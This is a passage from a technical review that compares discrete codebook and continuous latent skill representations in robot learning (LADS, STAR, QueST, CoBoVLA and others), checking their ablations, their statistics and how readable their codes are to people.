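Several codes are easy to name. Code 25 reaches forward with the gripper open, code 7 descends, and code 18 carries something forward and up. Code 27 closes the gripper in 91% of its segments, and codes 30 and 10 open it in all of theirs. The codebook learned these distinctions without labels. The list also includes the unclear codes.

Codes 20 and 28 are probably the least readable. Both have the gripper open, involve little average movement and occur in all ten tasks. Code 24 is similar, but with the gripper closed. Altogether, six codes have little average movement and no change in the gripper, and they label 944 of the 3,841 segments, about a quarter. An average near zero could mean that the hand barely moved, or that it moved left in half the segments and right in the other half. The dictionary gives no measure of spread, and it leaves out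 the hand's rotation, which the codes also have to describe.

Codes 9 and 17 both lower the hand by nearly the same amount with the gripper closed, but they occur in different tasks. Code 9 occurs mainly when the robot puts the bowl on the stove or the plate, while over 85% of code 17's segments come from turning on the stove. Someone who read only the short description "moves down, gripper closed" could not tell lowering a bowl from operating a knob, although the codebook separates the two.

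Grasping is spread out differently. Code 27 labels only 117 segments in 428 demonstrations, although seven of the ten tasks involve picking something up. Many grasps therefore probably happen between two segments, when a code with the gripper open is followed by one with it closed. A person looking for a single "grasp" code would miss most of them, but would find them by looking for the sequence "descend, then lift with the gripper closed".

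All these figures describe segments that people recorded and the encoder then labelled. They are good evidence that the labels are fairly consistent, at least for the gripper, but they don't show what the robot would do if someone set code 9 by hand.

### Consistency against reuse

The codes also depend on where the program cuts the demonstrations. Arora and colleagues chose the cuts that give the shortest description of each recording, after comparing them with a simple rule that cuts wherever the gripper opens or closes. They tried the shortest-description method with initial windows of 16, 32 and 64 steps.

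| Cutting method | Median codes per demonstration | Motion error | Three-code runs also found in another task | Distance between chains for the same task | Task correctly identified from its chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper events | 3 | 0.355 | 35% | 0.33 | 73% |
| Shortest description, 16-step start | 9 | 0.188 | 74% | 0.46 | 62% |
| Shortest description, 32-step start | 7 | 0.231 | 71% | 0.56 | 61% |
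| Shortest description, 64-step start | 3 | 0.328 | 61% | 0.50 | 59% |

A chain is the sequence of first-level codes for one demonstration. The distance between two chains is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length. For example, turning 25, 7, 0, 18 into 25, 5, 7, 0, 18 takes one insertion, so the distance is 0.2 if we divide by the length of the longer chain.

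Cutting at gripper events gives more consistent chains for each task. This might be partly because the chains are short, which leaves less room for disagreement. But the version with a 64-step start also has a median of three codes, and its chains are considerably less alike, at 0.50 compared with 0.33 for gripper cuts. Gripper-based chains were also easier to predict. In an earlier version of the system, the planner chose the right first code 80% of the time with gripper cuts and 59% of the time with the shortest-description method.

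From the 16-step start, the shortest-description method also roughly halves the motion error, and about three quarters of its three-code runs occur in more than one task. Arora and colleagues chose the method partly because such reuse helps when a robot has to combine old movements in a new way. They also wanted to avoid a hand-designed rule.

Reuse does not make codes readable, though, because a vague code such as 20 or 28, which occurs in every task, raises the reuse figure as much as a clear one. The rule based on gripper events might be the better choice for someone who has to monitor the robot, because it starts each segment at a moment that a person can see, although its codes reproduce the movement less accurately.

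### Duplicates and unused codes

Adding codes to a codebook could separate behaviours that had to share a code, but it could also produce several copies of the same skill. Qiao and colleagues trained their discrete diffusion skills for the larger AntMaze maze with 4, 8, 16 and 32 codes, and also varied the length of the codebook vectors from 32 to 256 numbers.

Eight codes with vectors of 64 numbers gave the best score, 88.9. Four codes did nearly as well, scoring between 76 and 85 at every vector length. With 32 codes, the robot scored 0 at the two shorter vector lengths and 78.2 and 76.8 at the two longer ones.

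Qiao and colleagues attribute this pattern to how similar the skills are to one another. With long vectors, additional codes can become similar to existing ones and produce similar behaviour, which wastes part of the codebook without hurting the robot's performance. With short vectors, the codes became more distinct as their number grew, and the high-level policy had trouble learning to choose among them. Qiao and colleagues report no measurement of how similar the codes were. If their account is right, the less successful robots had the more distinct codes, so a group that picks its codebook by success rate may well end up with duplicates.

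One suggested explanation is that a longer vector lets each skill hold more information. But a choice among 16 codes carries four bits regardless of vector length, so the length must matter for another reason, perhaps because it affects training.

Duplicate codes are a fairly mild problem for a human reader, who can give both the same name. But two codes could look the same in the replays and still differ at one junction in the maze that the replays never reached. Telling true duplicates from codes that differ only occasionally would take replays from many positions.

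Codebook collapse is the opposite problem, where the model uses too few codes. In their experiments with STAR, Li and colleagues found that a plain VQ-VAE used only 7 of its 16 codes. They replaced the straight-through gradient with one that depends on the angle between the encoder's output and the chosen code, so that segments assigned the same code can receive different updates. With this change, the model used all 16 codes. Average success on the LIBERO tasks was 93.6%, compared with 91.0% for a version without the new gradient.

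As evidence of balanced use, Li and colleagues note that the average frequency per code was 6.25%, compared with 14.29% per active code in the plain VQ-VAE. These numbers are just 1/16 and 1/7. The frequencies have to add up to 100%, so the averages would be the same however unevenly the model used its codes. An informative alternative is the effective number of codes,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = 2^{\mathcal{H}}, \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

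where $p_k$ is the share of segments under code $k$. If a model uses 16 codes equally, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 16. If one code has 70% of the segments and the other 15 have 2% each, the average frequency is still 6.25%, but $K_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 4.

Even perfectly balanced use is no evidence that codes have meaning, since assigning them at random would also produce it. In IRIS, for example, the most common code accounted for just over 1% of all uses, yet most of the codes remained unclear. Unused entries aren't necessarily a defect. In the artificial-machine test, Tamkin and colleagues trained feed-forward codebooks with 10,000 entries each. These ended up with between 11 and about 1,000 active entries, but models that started with smaller codebooks were less accurate.

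### Meaning spread over several codes

Many newer systems give the decoder several codes at once, which makes each code much less likely to have its own meaning. Suppose a robot has 16 behaviours, one for each combination of four objects and four directions, and its decoder takes two codes, one from each of two lists of four. There are $16!$, or about 21 trillion, ways to match the 16 pairs of codes to the 16 behaviours, and a flexible enough decoder could reproduce the recordings perfectly with any of them. Only $2 \times 4! \times 4! = 1{,}152$ of these use one list for the objects and the other for the directions. In nearly all the rest, a person would have to know both codes to name either the object or the direction.

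The arrangement that training produces isn't random, and networks may be more likely to learn the simpler ones. But the reconstruction loss is the same for all of them, which is essentially the explanation Eaton and colleagues gave for IRIS.

Residual codes have more structure than this example. The first code has to describe the movement as well as it can by itself, so it can have a meaning, as a single skill code can. CoBoVLA's dictionary of first-level codes fits this pattern. The second code is a correction, and its visible effect may depend on the first. Adding (−0.25, 0.25) to a latent always shifts it the same way, but the decoder could turn that shift into a slower pull after one first code and a wider reach after another.

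An experiment with STAR shows that the combination of codes affects performance. STAR normally chooses its residual codes in order, so that each choice can depend on the earlier ones. When Li and colleagues made it choose them independently, average success fell from 93.6% to 89.5%. One likely reason is that independent choices can produce mismatched pairs. If half the demonstrations use coarse code 1 with fine code A and the other half use coarse code 2 with fine code B, half of the independently chosen pairs would be ones that never occurred in training.

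STAR also adds a continuous correction to the action after decoding the codes. The network computes this correction from the camera images, the robot's state and the instruction, so the instruction can affect the robot's movements without going through the codes. Someone who could read every code would still be unable to fully explain the action, and how much they missed would depend on the size of the correction.

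QueST represents a single stretch of movement with a sequence of codes. With the settings that Mete and colleagues recommend, it turns 32 actions into eight codes from a list of about 1,000. They remark that individual codes mean nothing, and one of their comparisons is consistent with this. When they replaced their decoder, which can draw on the whole sequence, with one that mirrors the encoder, success on LIBERO-90 fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, but success on new tasks with five demonstrations each fell from 68.8% to 45.4%. Their map of the skill space also plots whole sequences, so its clusters for approaching, picking and placing don't show what any single code does.

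QueST's skills should be easier to interpret in one respect: its decoder never receives the robot's state, so a given sequence always produces the same commands to the arm. This avoids the problem Qiao and colleagues saw in AntMaze, where one code could mean different things in different places. When Mete and colleagues gave the decoder camera and state information, the robot did worse. However, there are far too many possible sequences to list in a dictionary, and the outcome of the same commands still depends on what is in front of the arm.

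*ROBOCODE* no longer chooses codes at all. Peng, Amarsaikhan and Soltani (2026), in *ROBOCODE*, describe each 16-step chunk of actions as a mixture of 32 codes. Each code $e_k$ has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how similar the code is to the encoder's output $z$:

$$g_k = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(\cos(z, e_k) - \delta)\big), \qquad c = \sum_{k=1}^{32} g_k\, e_k$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ sets how sharply the gate opens, and $\delta$ is the similarity at which the gate is half open. The decoder receives only the mixture $c$. On five simulated tasks, the system succeeded 75.6% of the time on average, compared with 68.8% for ACT, an established controller that predicts chunks of actions directly.

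Peng and colleagues call the representation interpretable and support this by showing, for four of the 32 codes, the three chunks that opened each code's gate the most. The chunks for code 3 vary a good deal in the first half and then stay nearly constant, while those for code 1 fluctuate rapidly throughout. These regularities are real, but a person cannot infer what the robot is trying to do from "fluctuates rapidly". The three strongest examples also reveal little about the many chunks in which the gate is only partly open.

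Peng and colleagues also show which tasks use which codes, counting a code as active if its gate exceeds 0.1. Code 15 is common in several tasks, and code 29 occurs mainly when the robot stacks cubes. But the gates never close completely, so 20 codes with gates at 0.05 would all count as inactive even though their combined weight equals that of one fully open gate. Tamkin and colleagues worry about such weak signals in continuous representations and prefer codes that are either on or off. The training loss in *ROBOCODE* penalises open gates, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

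The number of codes on the list therefore says little about how much a person would have to learn.

| System | Input that describes the skill to the decoder | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | One code from 16 | 16 |
| Arora and colleagues | A coarse code and a fine code for each segment, from 32 each | 1,024 per segment |
| Mete and colleagues | Eight codes in order, from about 1,000 | About $10^{24}$ |
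| Peng and colleagues | A mixture of 32 codes | A continuous range |

The mixture in *ROBOCODE* is a continuous skill space with 32 named directions, so if its codes are readable, that would be evidence that a continuous latent can be readable too.

### Agreement between training runs

Testing whether codes are stable requires comparing their meanings across codebooks trained from different seeds, and none of the measurements above does this. Qiao and colleagues used five seeds, Li and colleagues three, and Mete and colleagues between four and nine, to show how much success rates vary. STAR's overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, but two codebooks can divide up behaviour quite differently and still support equally good robots. Arora and colleagues list success rates of 94%, 90% and 90% for three seeds of CoBoVLA, but they trained the action codebook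 once and then froze it, so their dictionary describes a single run of codebook training.

The comparison of starting windows for CoBoVLA is the closest thing to a stability test. Arora and colleagues write that the data determine how long the segments are, because all three starting points moved towards the same length. After eight rounds of training, however, the median segment was 13 steps long from the 16-step start, 16 from the 32-step start and 38 from the 64-step start. The 16-step run placed a border within three steps of 87% of the moments when the gripper opened or closed. The 64-step run did so for 26%, and most of the others fell inside a segment. More training might have brought the runs closer together.

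## Matched comparisons of discrete and continuous skills

Removing the codebook from a working system and retraining the system is the most direct test of what the codebook contributes, but it always changes other things too. A high-level policy that picks from a codebook can output one probability per code, while one that picks from a continuous space has to output a vector or a distribution over vectors. The limit on information usually changes too, from about 4.3 bits for a choice among 20 codes to a limit that depends on the KL weight in a VAE. If the discrete version does better, the reason could be the rounding of vectors to codes, the easier choice for the high-level policy or the tighter limit on information.

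### How LADS learns its codes

LADS, built by Jiang and colleagues, addresses a weakness of LISA. LISA learns its codes and its response to instructions in one step, so problems with either can harm the other. In LADS, an encoder picks each code based on the next $H$ steps of a recording, and the high-level policy learns to predict that code from the instruction and the recording so far. A stop-gradient prevents the high-level policy's mistakes from changing the codebook.

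Another loss ties the codes to language. One small network turns the sequence of codes in a recording into a vector $u$. A second network does the same for the instruction, starting from the text embedding of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and outputs a vector $v$. For recording $i$ in a training batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j / T)}$$

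where $j$ runs over the instructions in the batch and $T$ is a learned scaling factor. A mirror-image term compares each instruction with all the recordings. Suppose the batch has three recordings, and the scaled product is 2 for the right instruction and 0 for the other two. The fraction is then 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If the codes carried no information about the instruction, the network could do no better on average than treating all three as equally likely, for a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

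This loss favours code sequences that a program could use to identify the right instruction. But the loss applies to the whole sequence, so no single code has to match a word or a task.

### Removing the codebook from LADS

The main ablation uses LOReL with camera images, 20 codes and a horizon of ten steps, so there are two codes per episode. Jiang and colleagues trained each version from three seeds. The table gives average success on the six familiar instructions, with the standard deviation across seeds. The bottom right value comes from a separate baseline in the same paper.

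| Latent | What the high-level policy predicts | Success with language alignment | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | A probability for each code | 52.5% ± 2.1 | 6.2% ± 5.2 |
| Codebook | A vector, rounded to the nearest code | 43.7% ± 7.8 | not reported |
| VAE | A continuous latent | 44.1% ± 7.2 | 17.4% ± 24.1 |

Replacing the codebook with a VAE lowered success by 8.4 percentage points, which the paper presents as a sign that a discrete space is important. But success fell just as far in the middle row, which keeps the codebook and changes only how the high-level policy chooses from it. The advantage therefore seems to come from assigning probabilities to a list of options, which a codebook makes possible. Rounding a latent to the nearest entry brought no visible benefit by itself.

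The 8.4-point difference is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 4.3 points from three seeds per version. The two versions scored about the same on rephrased instructions (36.2% for the codebook and 36.6% for the VAE), but the codebook scored higher on commands that combine tasks (24.0% compared with 18.2%).

Language alignment made a much larger difference. Without it, the discrete system almost stopped working. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the LOReL recordings come from a random policy, so much of the movement in them has little to do with any task. An encoder trained only to reproduce the actions will use its codes to represent that movement, and the instruction will then be a poor predictor of which code comes next.

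The VAE baseline without alignment scored 17.4%. Comparing that with 52.5% for the full system would exaggerate the benefit of quantisation, because the baseline lacks both the codebook and the alignment. According to the paper's appendix, all its other settings match those of LADS. The right comparison is therefore with the codebook without alignment, which the VAE outperformed on average. However, the VAE's three runs varied widely. Since a success rate can't be negative, a mean of 17.4 and a standard deviation of 24.1 imply that one run learned useful skills without any alignment, reaching at least 45%, while the other two nearly failed, averaging less than 4%.

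In this test, alignment raised the codebook's score by 46 points and the VAE's by 27. Quantisation, together with the change in how the policy chooses, raised the score by 8 points with alignment and lowered it by 11 without.

The results differ in other settings. When LADS received the exact state of the scene instead of images, Jiang and colleagues set the alignment loss weight to zero. The codebook still reached 68.3%, against 47.7% for the VAE, a gap of more than four standard errors. The state is a list of 15 numbers that includes the objects' positions, so perhaps the encoder can easily detect which object moved and depends less on the words.

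In Franka Kitchen, where people recorded demonstrations by deliberately doing the tasks, language alignment mattered less than quantisation. The full system completed an average of 2.25 out of four subtasks, compared with 2.15 without alignment, 2.01 with an aligned VAE and 1.93 with an unaligned VAE. So language alignment can matter far more than quantisation, but only where the recordings give the encoder little guidance.

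The tuning may also have favoured the discrete system. Jiang and colleagues tried several codebook sizes and horizons for it, but for the VAE they list one KL weight per environment and report no search over alternatives.

### Steering between two tasks

The group also plotted the path of the robot's gripper over the first ten steps of ten episodes for the command "open drawer and move black mug right", along with the paths for the two separate commands. With the codebook, the gripper headed for either the drawer or the mug. With the VAE, it headed between them, which made it less likely to complete either task.

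As noted earlier, recordings of the same command can differ in which task comes first, and a policy that predicts a single vector may settle between them. Suppose the drawer latents lie at 0 on some axis, the mug latents lie at 1, and each comes first half the time. A policy that predicts a single value $z$ and pays the squared error faces the average loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z - 0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(z - 1)^2$$

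which is smallest at $z = 0.5$. A policy that outputs probabilities gives each option 50% and then picks one. Jiang and colleagues checked this by plotting 50 predicted latents per command, and those for the combined command did tend to fall between the other two groups. They saw the same thing in the version that keeps the codebook but predicts a vector. There, rounding guarantees that the decoder gets a familiar code, but the entry nearest to 0.5 might belong to a third behaviour such as turning the tap.

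This result is somewhat relevant to readability because it shows that unpredictable latents halfway between two skills occur in practice. A policy that selects one code from a list avoids them.

But this result is mainly about how a policy makes choices. A continuous policy could also commit to one option if it predicted a distribution with several peaks, such as a mixture of Gaussians, and sampled from one of them. Jiang and colleagues did not test such a policy. Their plots are also coloured by command, so they don't show what any particular code does.

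The paper does examine individual codes in the discrete version, using word clouds for all 20. The word clouds use only single-task instructions, which avoids the mixing that longer commands cause. Most codes go with one task, and several tasks have more than one code. For example, "turn faucet left" has codes 0, 7, 9 and 11.

Jiang and colleagues then set some codes by hand. Codes 2, 3, 6 and 10 all go with "open drawer". Codes 2, 6 and 10 moved the arm towards the drawer along slightly different paths, while code 3 moved it the opposite way. They suspect that code 3 is the pull that follows once the gripper holds the handle. If so, "open drawer" fits all four codes, but someone relying on that label would be wrong about which way code 3 moves the arm from the starting position.

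The paper reports no test of fixed continuous latents, although the same test was possible with its aligned VAE. Computing the alignment loss on recordings held out from training would have provided another comparison with almost no extra work. This loss measures how well a latent sequence identifies its instruction, and it works for both discrete and continuous latents. For the VAE, the paper gives only success rates and the gripper and latent plots.

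### LISA's continuous version and the k-means baselines

Garg and colleagues expected continuous skills to do better than discrete ones in LISA, because the skill predictor would have more skills to choose from. Continuous skills did better on BabyAI's hardest level, with 51% success against 47% for discrete codes. Discrete codes did better on LOReL with exact states, with 66.7% against 60.0%.

Neither difference means much. The BabyAI ablations used one seed and 100 test instructions, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points from test sampling alone. Shortening the horizon from ten steps to five raised the discrete version's score from 47% to 52%, which is more than enough to reverse the result.

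On LOReL, the discrete figure has been hard to reproduce. Jiang and colleagues ran into the same codebook collapse as Ju's group, replaced LISA's quantisation code with a newer version and got 38.6%. Nobody seems to have rerun the continuous version, so it is unclear which would score higher today.

As noted earlier, Garg and colleagues consider the continuous skills harder to interpret, but they did not measure this.

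Garg and colleagues also compared LISA with a much simpler discrete method. They joined the instruction and state vectors at each point in the BabyAI recordings, grouped the results with k-means and trained a policy on the cluster centres. This policy succeeded 20.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% for LISA, over three seeds each. They blame the distance measure, since language and state vectors lie in different spaces and adding up their squared differences makes little sense.

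Jiang and colleagues tried a similar approach, compressing the observations with t-SNE, grouping them into 20 clusters and training the high-level policy to predict the cluster where the robot should be at the end of each segment. The policy reached 32.4% on LOReL with exact states, compared with 47.7% for the continuous VAE. In Franka Kitchen, it completed an average of 0.66 subtasks, compared with 1.93 for the VAE.

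Comparing these baselines with a learned codebook is useful because both methods are discrete. A finite list evidently isn't enough to produce good skills, and what the list groups together matters a great deal. The baselines also show how skills might be easy to interpret but work poorly. A cluster of states in which the gripper is next to the drawer would be very easy to name, even if a robot that navigated by such clusters rarely opened the drawer. Neither paper reports examining what its clusters contained.

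### CoBoVLA without rounding

Arora and colleagues ran a comparison that changes fewer variables than most. They trained a continuous version of CoBoVLA's planner on the vectors that the text encoder produces just before rounding, using the same data and procedure as for the discrete planner. On 200 sampled paraphrases, the discrete planner succeeded 77% of the time and the continuous one 65.5%. On 100 episodes with standard wording, the success rates were 93% and 82%.

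Their explanation is that rounding absorbs the errors of a small text encoder. A slightly wrong vector still rounds to exactly the right code as long as no other code is closer. This is plausible for paraphrases, but it is less obvious why rounding should help with the standard wording, which presumably produces the same vector every time.

Each planner was trained only once, which is a serious limitation because the gap between them is concentrated in two of the ten tasks. Both involve moving a wine bottle, and they account for 15 of the discrete planner's 23 extra successes on paraphrases and 8 of its 11 on standard wording. On the other eight tasks, the discrete planner succeeded in 126 of 159 paraphrase episodes and the continuous planner in 118. With standard wording, the discrete planner succeeded in 75 of 80 episodes and the continuous planner in 72. The continuous planner may, by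 chance, not have learned to handle the wine bottle properly in its one training run, and that could explain most of the gap.

The continuous planner also used an encoder trained with a codebook, so the commitment loss had pulled the encoder's vectors towards the codebook's entries. The experiment therefore tests the effect of removing the rounding from a discrete system. A text encoder designed for continuous output might do better.

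### Exploring with discrete and continuous skills

To compare learning speed, Qiao and colleagues trained discrete and continuous skills on the same AntMaze recordings, then had a new high-level policy learn by trial and error which skills to use in the two larger mazes. The policy soon found its way to the goal with discrete skills, but it explored poorly and struggled to make progress with continuous ones.

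The discrete version had 32 codes, each a vector of 128 numbers, and the continuous space had eight dimensions. Part of the advantage surely comes from the finite list of codes, since an untrained policy can try every code from one position in 32 attempts. But in the group's codebook ablation, 32 codes worked in the larger maze only with long vectors. The comparison is therefore between a discrete setting that was known to work and one continuous setting, with no sign that the group tried other continuous ones.

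Nobody has shown that these 32 codes are easy to name, since the group's replays used models with only four codes. Faster exploration would be just as valuable if the engineers understood none of the codes.

In PlayFusion, Chen and colleagues found that removing the codebook from the action generator barely changed the success rate on one simulated benchmark (45.2% with the codebook and 45.3% without) and lowered it from 58.7% to 55.1% on another. Removing the language codebook lowered the success rate by about five percentage points on each.

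### Success as a stand-in for meaning

All these robot experiments measure whether the robot completes tasks or how fast it learns. Those measures are reasonable for choosing a design, but a success rate is weak evidence of what a person could learn from the latents. For example, LADS's code 3 may well help the robot open drawers even though its label is misleading about direction.

Designers often have reasons besides interpretability for choosing discrete codes. *SLAC* (2025), a method in which a robot practises in simulation before it learns in the real world, supports both discrete and continuous latents. It uses discrete ones because a compact set of distinguishable behaviours suits hierarchical reinforcement learning, and because earlier work on skill discovery did the same.

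The alignment results are more relevant to readability, because an alignment loss acts directly on the link between latents and words. The loss also works without a codebook. In LADS, the aligned VAE averaged 44.1%, compared with 6.2% for the unaligned codebook. Engineers can train either discrete or continuous latents to correspond to instructions.

### Latent actions learned from video

Since 2025, much of the work on discrete and continuous latents has moved to video. Recordings with robot actions are scarce and videos are plentiful, so researchers try to infer from the pictures what the action must have been. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey, describes the usual procedure. An encoder sees an earlier frame $o_t$ and a later one $o_{t+1}$, and produces a latent action $z_t$. A second network then has to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the latent:

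$$z_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \| o_{t+1} - p(o_t, z_t) \|$$

The frames in this formula can also be feature vectors from a vision network. A smaller set of robot recordings later connects the latents to motor commands.

If nothing limits $z_t$, the encoder can copy the later frame into it. Some systems prevent this with a codebook and others with a penalty on a continuous latent. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026), a survey, lists LAPA and UniVLA as discrete methods and CoMo as a continuous one. It says a finite vocabulary can support "dictionary-style grounding", which is close to the claim that skill codes are readable. But *OneLA* (2026) points out that latents trained to predict frames can retain appearance and uncontrolled changes as well as motion. A codebook entry might therefore represent the movement of a shadow. These latents also describe the change between two frames,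 an interval that is often much shorter than a skill.

Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest matched comparison in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*. They kept the network and the 64-dimensional latent the same and changed only the method of limiting the latent. The table shows average success over five ways of using the latents, with three seeds each.

| Limit on the latent | Type | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin2.0 |
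|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain autoencoder) | continuous | 91.3% | 44.5% | 85.2% |
| VAE | continuous | 91.0% | 43.3% | 85.9% |
| Sparsity penalty | continuous | 91.5% | 46.8% | 83.1% |
| SIGReg, another penalty | continuous | 90.8% | 46.7% | 84.1% |
| VQ-VAE | discrete | 91.0% | 51.7% | 82.1% |

On LIBERO, the types of limit performed about equally well. The codebook did best by about five points on LIBERO-Plus, which here means LIBERO tasks in which the robot starts in a different state. It did worst on RoboTwin2.0, a set of two-arm tasks. Bu and colleagues conclude that the type of limit has a fairly small effect and its strength matters more. They also suggest that discrete latents may work better in unfamiliar conditions.

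Whatever causes the advantage on LIBERO-Plus, it does not depend on anyone or anything reading the codes while the robot acts. In one of the five ways of using the latents, they serve only to train the vision-language model. The finished robot predicts its actions directly without producing a latent, so an engineer would have no code to look up. The codebook scored 53.7% on LIBERO-Plus that way, its best result of the five.

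The study also includes a measure a little closer to meaning, which is how accurately a small network, called a probe, predicts the physical action from the latent. Bu and colleagues found that the probe's error was a less reliable guide to the robot's eventual success than the error in predicting the later frame. Latents that make the movement easy to recover don't necessarily produce the most successful robot, which is another reason not to infer meaning from success.

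Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, compared continuous and discrete latents on a large collection of ordinary online videos, where people dance, cars drive into view and the camera moves. They limited the continuous latents with a sparsity penalty or VAE-style noise, and made the discrete ones with a codebook that resets unused codes. The accuracy of the continuous latents varied widely with how tightly they were limited. The codebook barely improved on a model with no latent. In one clip of a man walking into the scene, the continuous latents captured his entrance, but the discrete ones captured only some of the motion.

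They also moved continuous latents from one video to another. A latent inferred from a clip in which someone enters a room could make the model predict a person entering a different scene. Continuous latents therefore passed the same kind of intervention test as LISA's code 14. Their meaning is less general than this suggests, because the videos share no common body or robot and the latents mostly describe changes at a position relative to the camera. The same latent may stand for "something comes in from the left", whatever that something is. The codebook may also have failed mainly because its capacity was too small, since online videos contain far more kinds of events than a robot encounters at a table with a drawer and a tap.

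*CARE* (2026) has the most direct comparison of meaning. A classifier predicted a semantic label from the first frame of a LIBERO-Goal recording and the next nine latent actions.

| Input to the classifier | Type of latent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First frame only | none | 31.0% |
| First frame and nine LAPA latents | discrete | 64.1% |
| First frame and nine CoMo latents | continuous | 71.2% |
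| First frame and nine CARE latents | continuous | 84.2% |
| First frame and the next nine frames | none | 80.4% |

Both continuous methods did better than the discrete one. A second test measured how well a linear probe could recover information from the latents, and CARE again had the lowest error on all three groups of tasks. The percentages in the paper imply that LAPA's error was about 48% higher than CoMo's on LIBERO-Goal and 5% higher on the spatial arrangement tasks, but about 2% lower on the long tasks.

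LAPA, CoMo and CARE differ in how they train as well as in whether they quantise, so the codebook may not be the reason for LAPA's lower score. The classifier can also combine every number in nine latents in ways that nobody could follow by eye, so a high score shows only that the information is present somewhere in the sequence. A person with a list of LAPA's codes might still find one of them easier to name than a single CARE vector, but the test doesn't measure this.

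## How readable continuous skill spaces can be made

Most comparisons so far have been between a codebook and a plain VAE. The VAE is a weak baseline, because Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result implies that its axes need not mean anything to a person. Engineers can tie an axis to a meaning while the network trains, or search a trained network for directions and regions that already have a meaning. Both methods take extra work, as does naming the codes in a codebook.

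### Moving along one axis

The usual way to interpret a continuous latent is latent traversal. A person fixes every coordinate of $z$ except one, moves that one in steps from −2 to 2, and watches how the behaviour changes. About 95% of a standard Gaussian prior lies in that range, so training covers most of the range. If the arm presses harder at each step and nothing else changes, the person can name the axis "force". They then need to repeat the test with other values of the fixed coordinates and from other starting positions, because the same axis could control force in one part of the space and speed in another.

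A continuous scale describes force and speed better than discrete labels do. If the recorded presses range evenly from 0 to 8 newtons, four codes would divide them into bands 2 newtons wide, and someone who knows only the code couldn't tell a press of 4.1 newtons from one of 5.9. An axis can represent that difference. A few tests also reveal more about an axis than about a set of codes, where testing codes 3 and 9 reveals nothing about code 5. If a latent of −1 gives 2 newtons, a latent of 1 gives 6, and the force rises steadily along the axis, then every value in between gives a force between 2 and 6 newtons. Retraining may flip or stretch the axis, but a few new tests would show that.

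Direction needs two coordinates, since a single number would have to jump from 359 degrees back to 0. A choice between objects doesn't fit a continuous scale. In a pouring task in *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* (Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020), moving one axis from −2 to 2 gradually shifted the robot's planned path from a red cup to a blue one. The axis is easy to read, but at values near the middle the robot would presumably pour the contents between the cups. LADS's VAE variant had the same problem with the drawer and the mug.

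### Labels that shape an axis

Hristov and Ramamoorthy gave the pouring axis its meaning by using labels from the person giving the demonstrations. In their main experiment, a person steered the arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to dab a table with a sponge near a red cube. Each of the 100 demonstrations got only one label, such as "soft", even if the dab was also slow and to the left. The ten labels formed five pairs: left and right, front and behind, soft and hard, short and long, slow and fast.

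The latent had eight coordinates. The researchers assigned one to each pair of labels and left three free. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \gamma \sum_{j} \mathrm{CE}(c_j w_j,\, y_j)$$

where $x$ is the recorded trajectory and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, $c_j$ is the coordinate for pair $j$, $w_j$ is a set of learned weights, and CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for predicting the label $y_j$ badly. The sum skips every pair for which the demonstration has no label.

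The label predictor has one layer and takes a single coordinate as input. For "soft" and "hard", the predicted probability of "hard" might be $1/(1 + e^{-2c_j})$, which is 12% at $c_j = -1$ and 88% at $c_j = 1$. Because this curve only rises, training can reduce the penalty only by moving soft dabs towards one end of the axis and hard dabs towards the other. The reconstruction term, not the labels, has to determine where a slightly softer dab goes, since the decoder needs information about how hard to press.

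To test the result, the researchers chose a label, sampled latents that matched it, and used hand-written rules to check whether the generated trajectories fitted the label. They drew 1,000 samples per label on each of five new images. One model, which I will call the categorical model, mixed categorical and continuous latents and received the same labels as the others. The table shows the share of trajectories that fitted their label.

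| Model | Soft | Hard | Short | Long | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE without labels | 4% | 95% | 96% | 59% | 93% | 52% |
| VAE with labels | 92% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 68% |
| Adversarial autoencoder (also continuous) with labels | 98% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Categorical model with labels | 84% | 98% | 98% | 69% | 88% | 74% |

The categorical model did reasonably well on single labels. When Hristov and Ramamoorthy combined labels, for example by asking for a dab that was hard, long and fast, it did worse than both continuous models with labels. They attribute this to the categorical model having learned the movements in an entangled form, so that going from slow to fast changed more than one latent.

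This is a rare case in which the continuous and discrete models got the same supervision and the continuous ones were easier to control. But the properties were already continuous, and the categorical model had less capacity and was not a VQ-VAE. The robot never carried out the generated trajectories, so the scores measure only planned movements.

Each label took only about ten demonstrations, but the set of labels is fixed in advance. The three free coordinates hold whatever else the decoder needs, and their axes are as arbitrary as those of any other VAE. Someone who can read all five labelled axes may therefore still miss part of what the robot is about to do.

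### One component for each part of the world

A robot that practises without demonstrations has no labels to learn from. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the structure of the state instead. Their method, DUSDi, needs a state that someone has already divided into factors, such as the robot's location, the electric appliances and the objects in view. It gives each factor $S^i$ its own skill component $Z^i$ and rewards the robot for increasing

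$$\sum_{i} I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $S^{\neg i}$ means all the other factors, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The robot gains reward when an observer could work out component $i$ from factor $i$, and loses a little when the observer could work it out from anything else.

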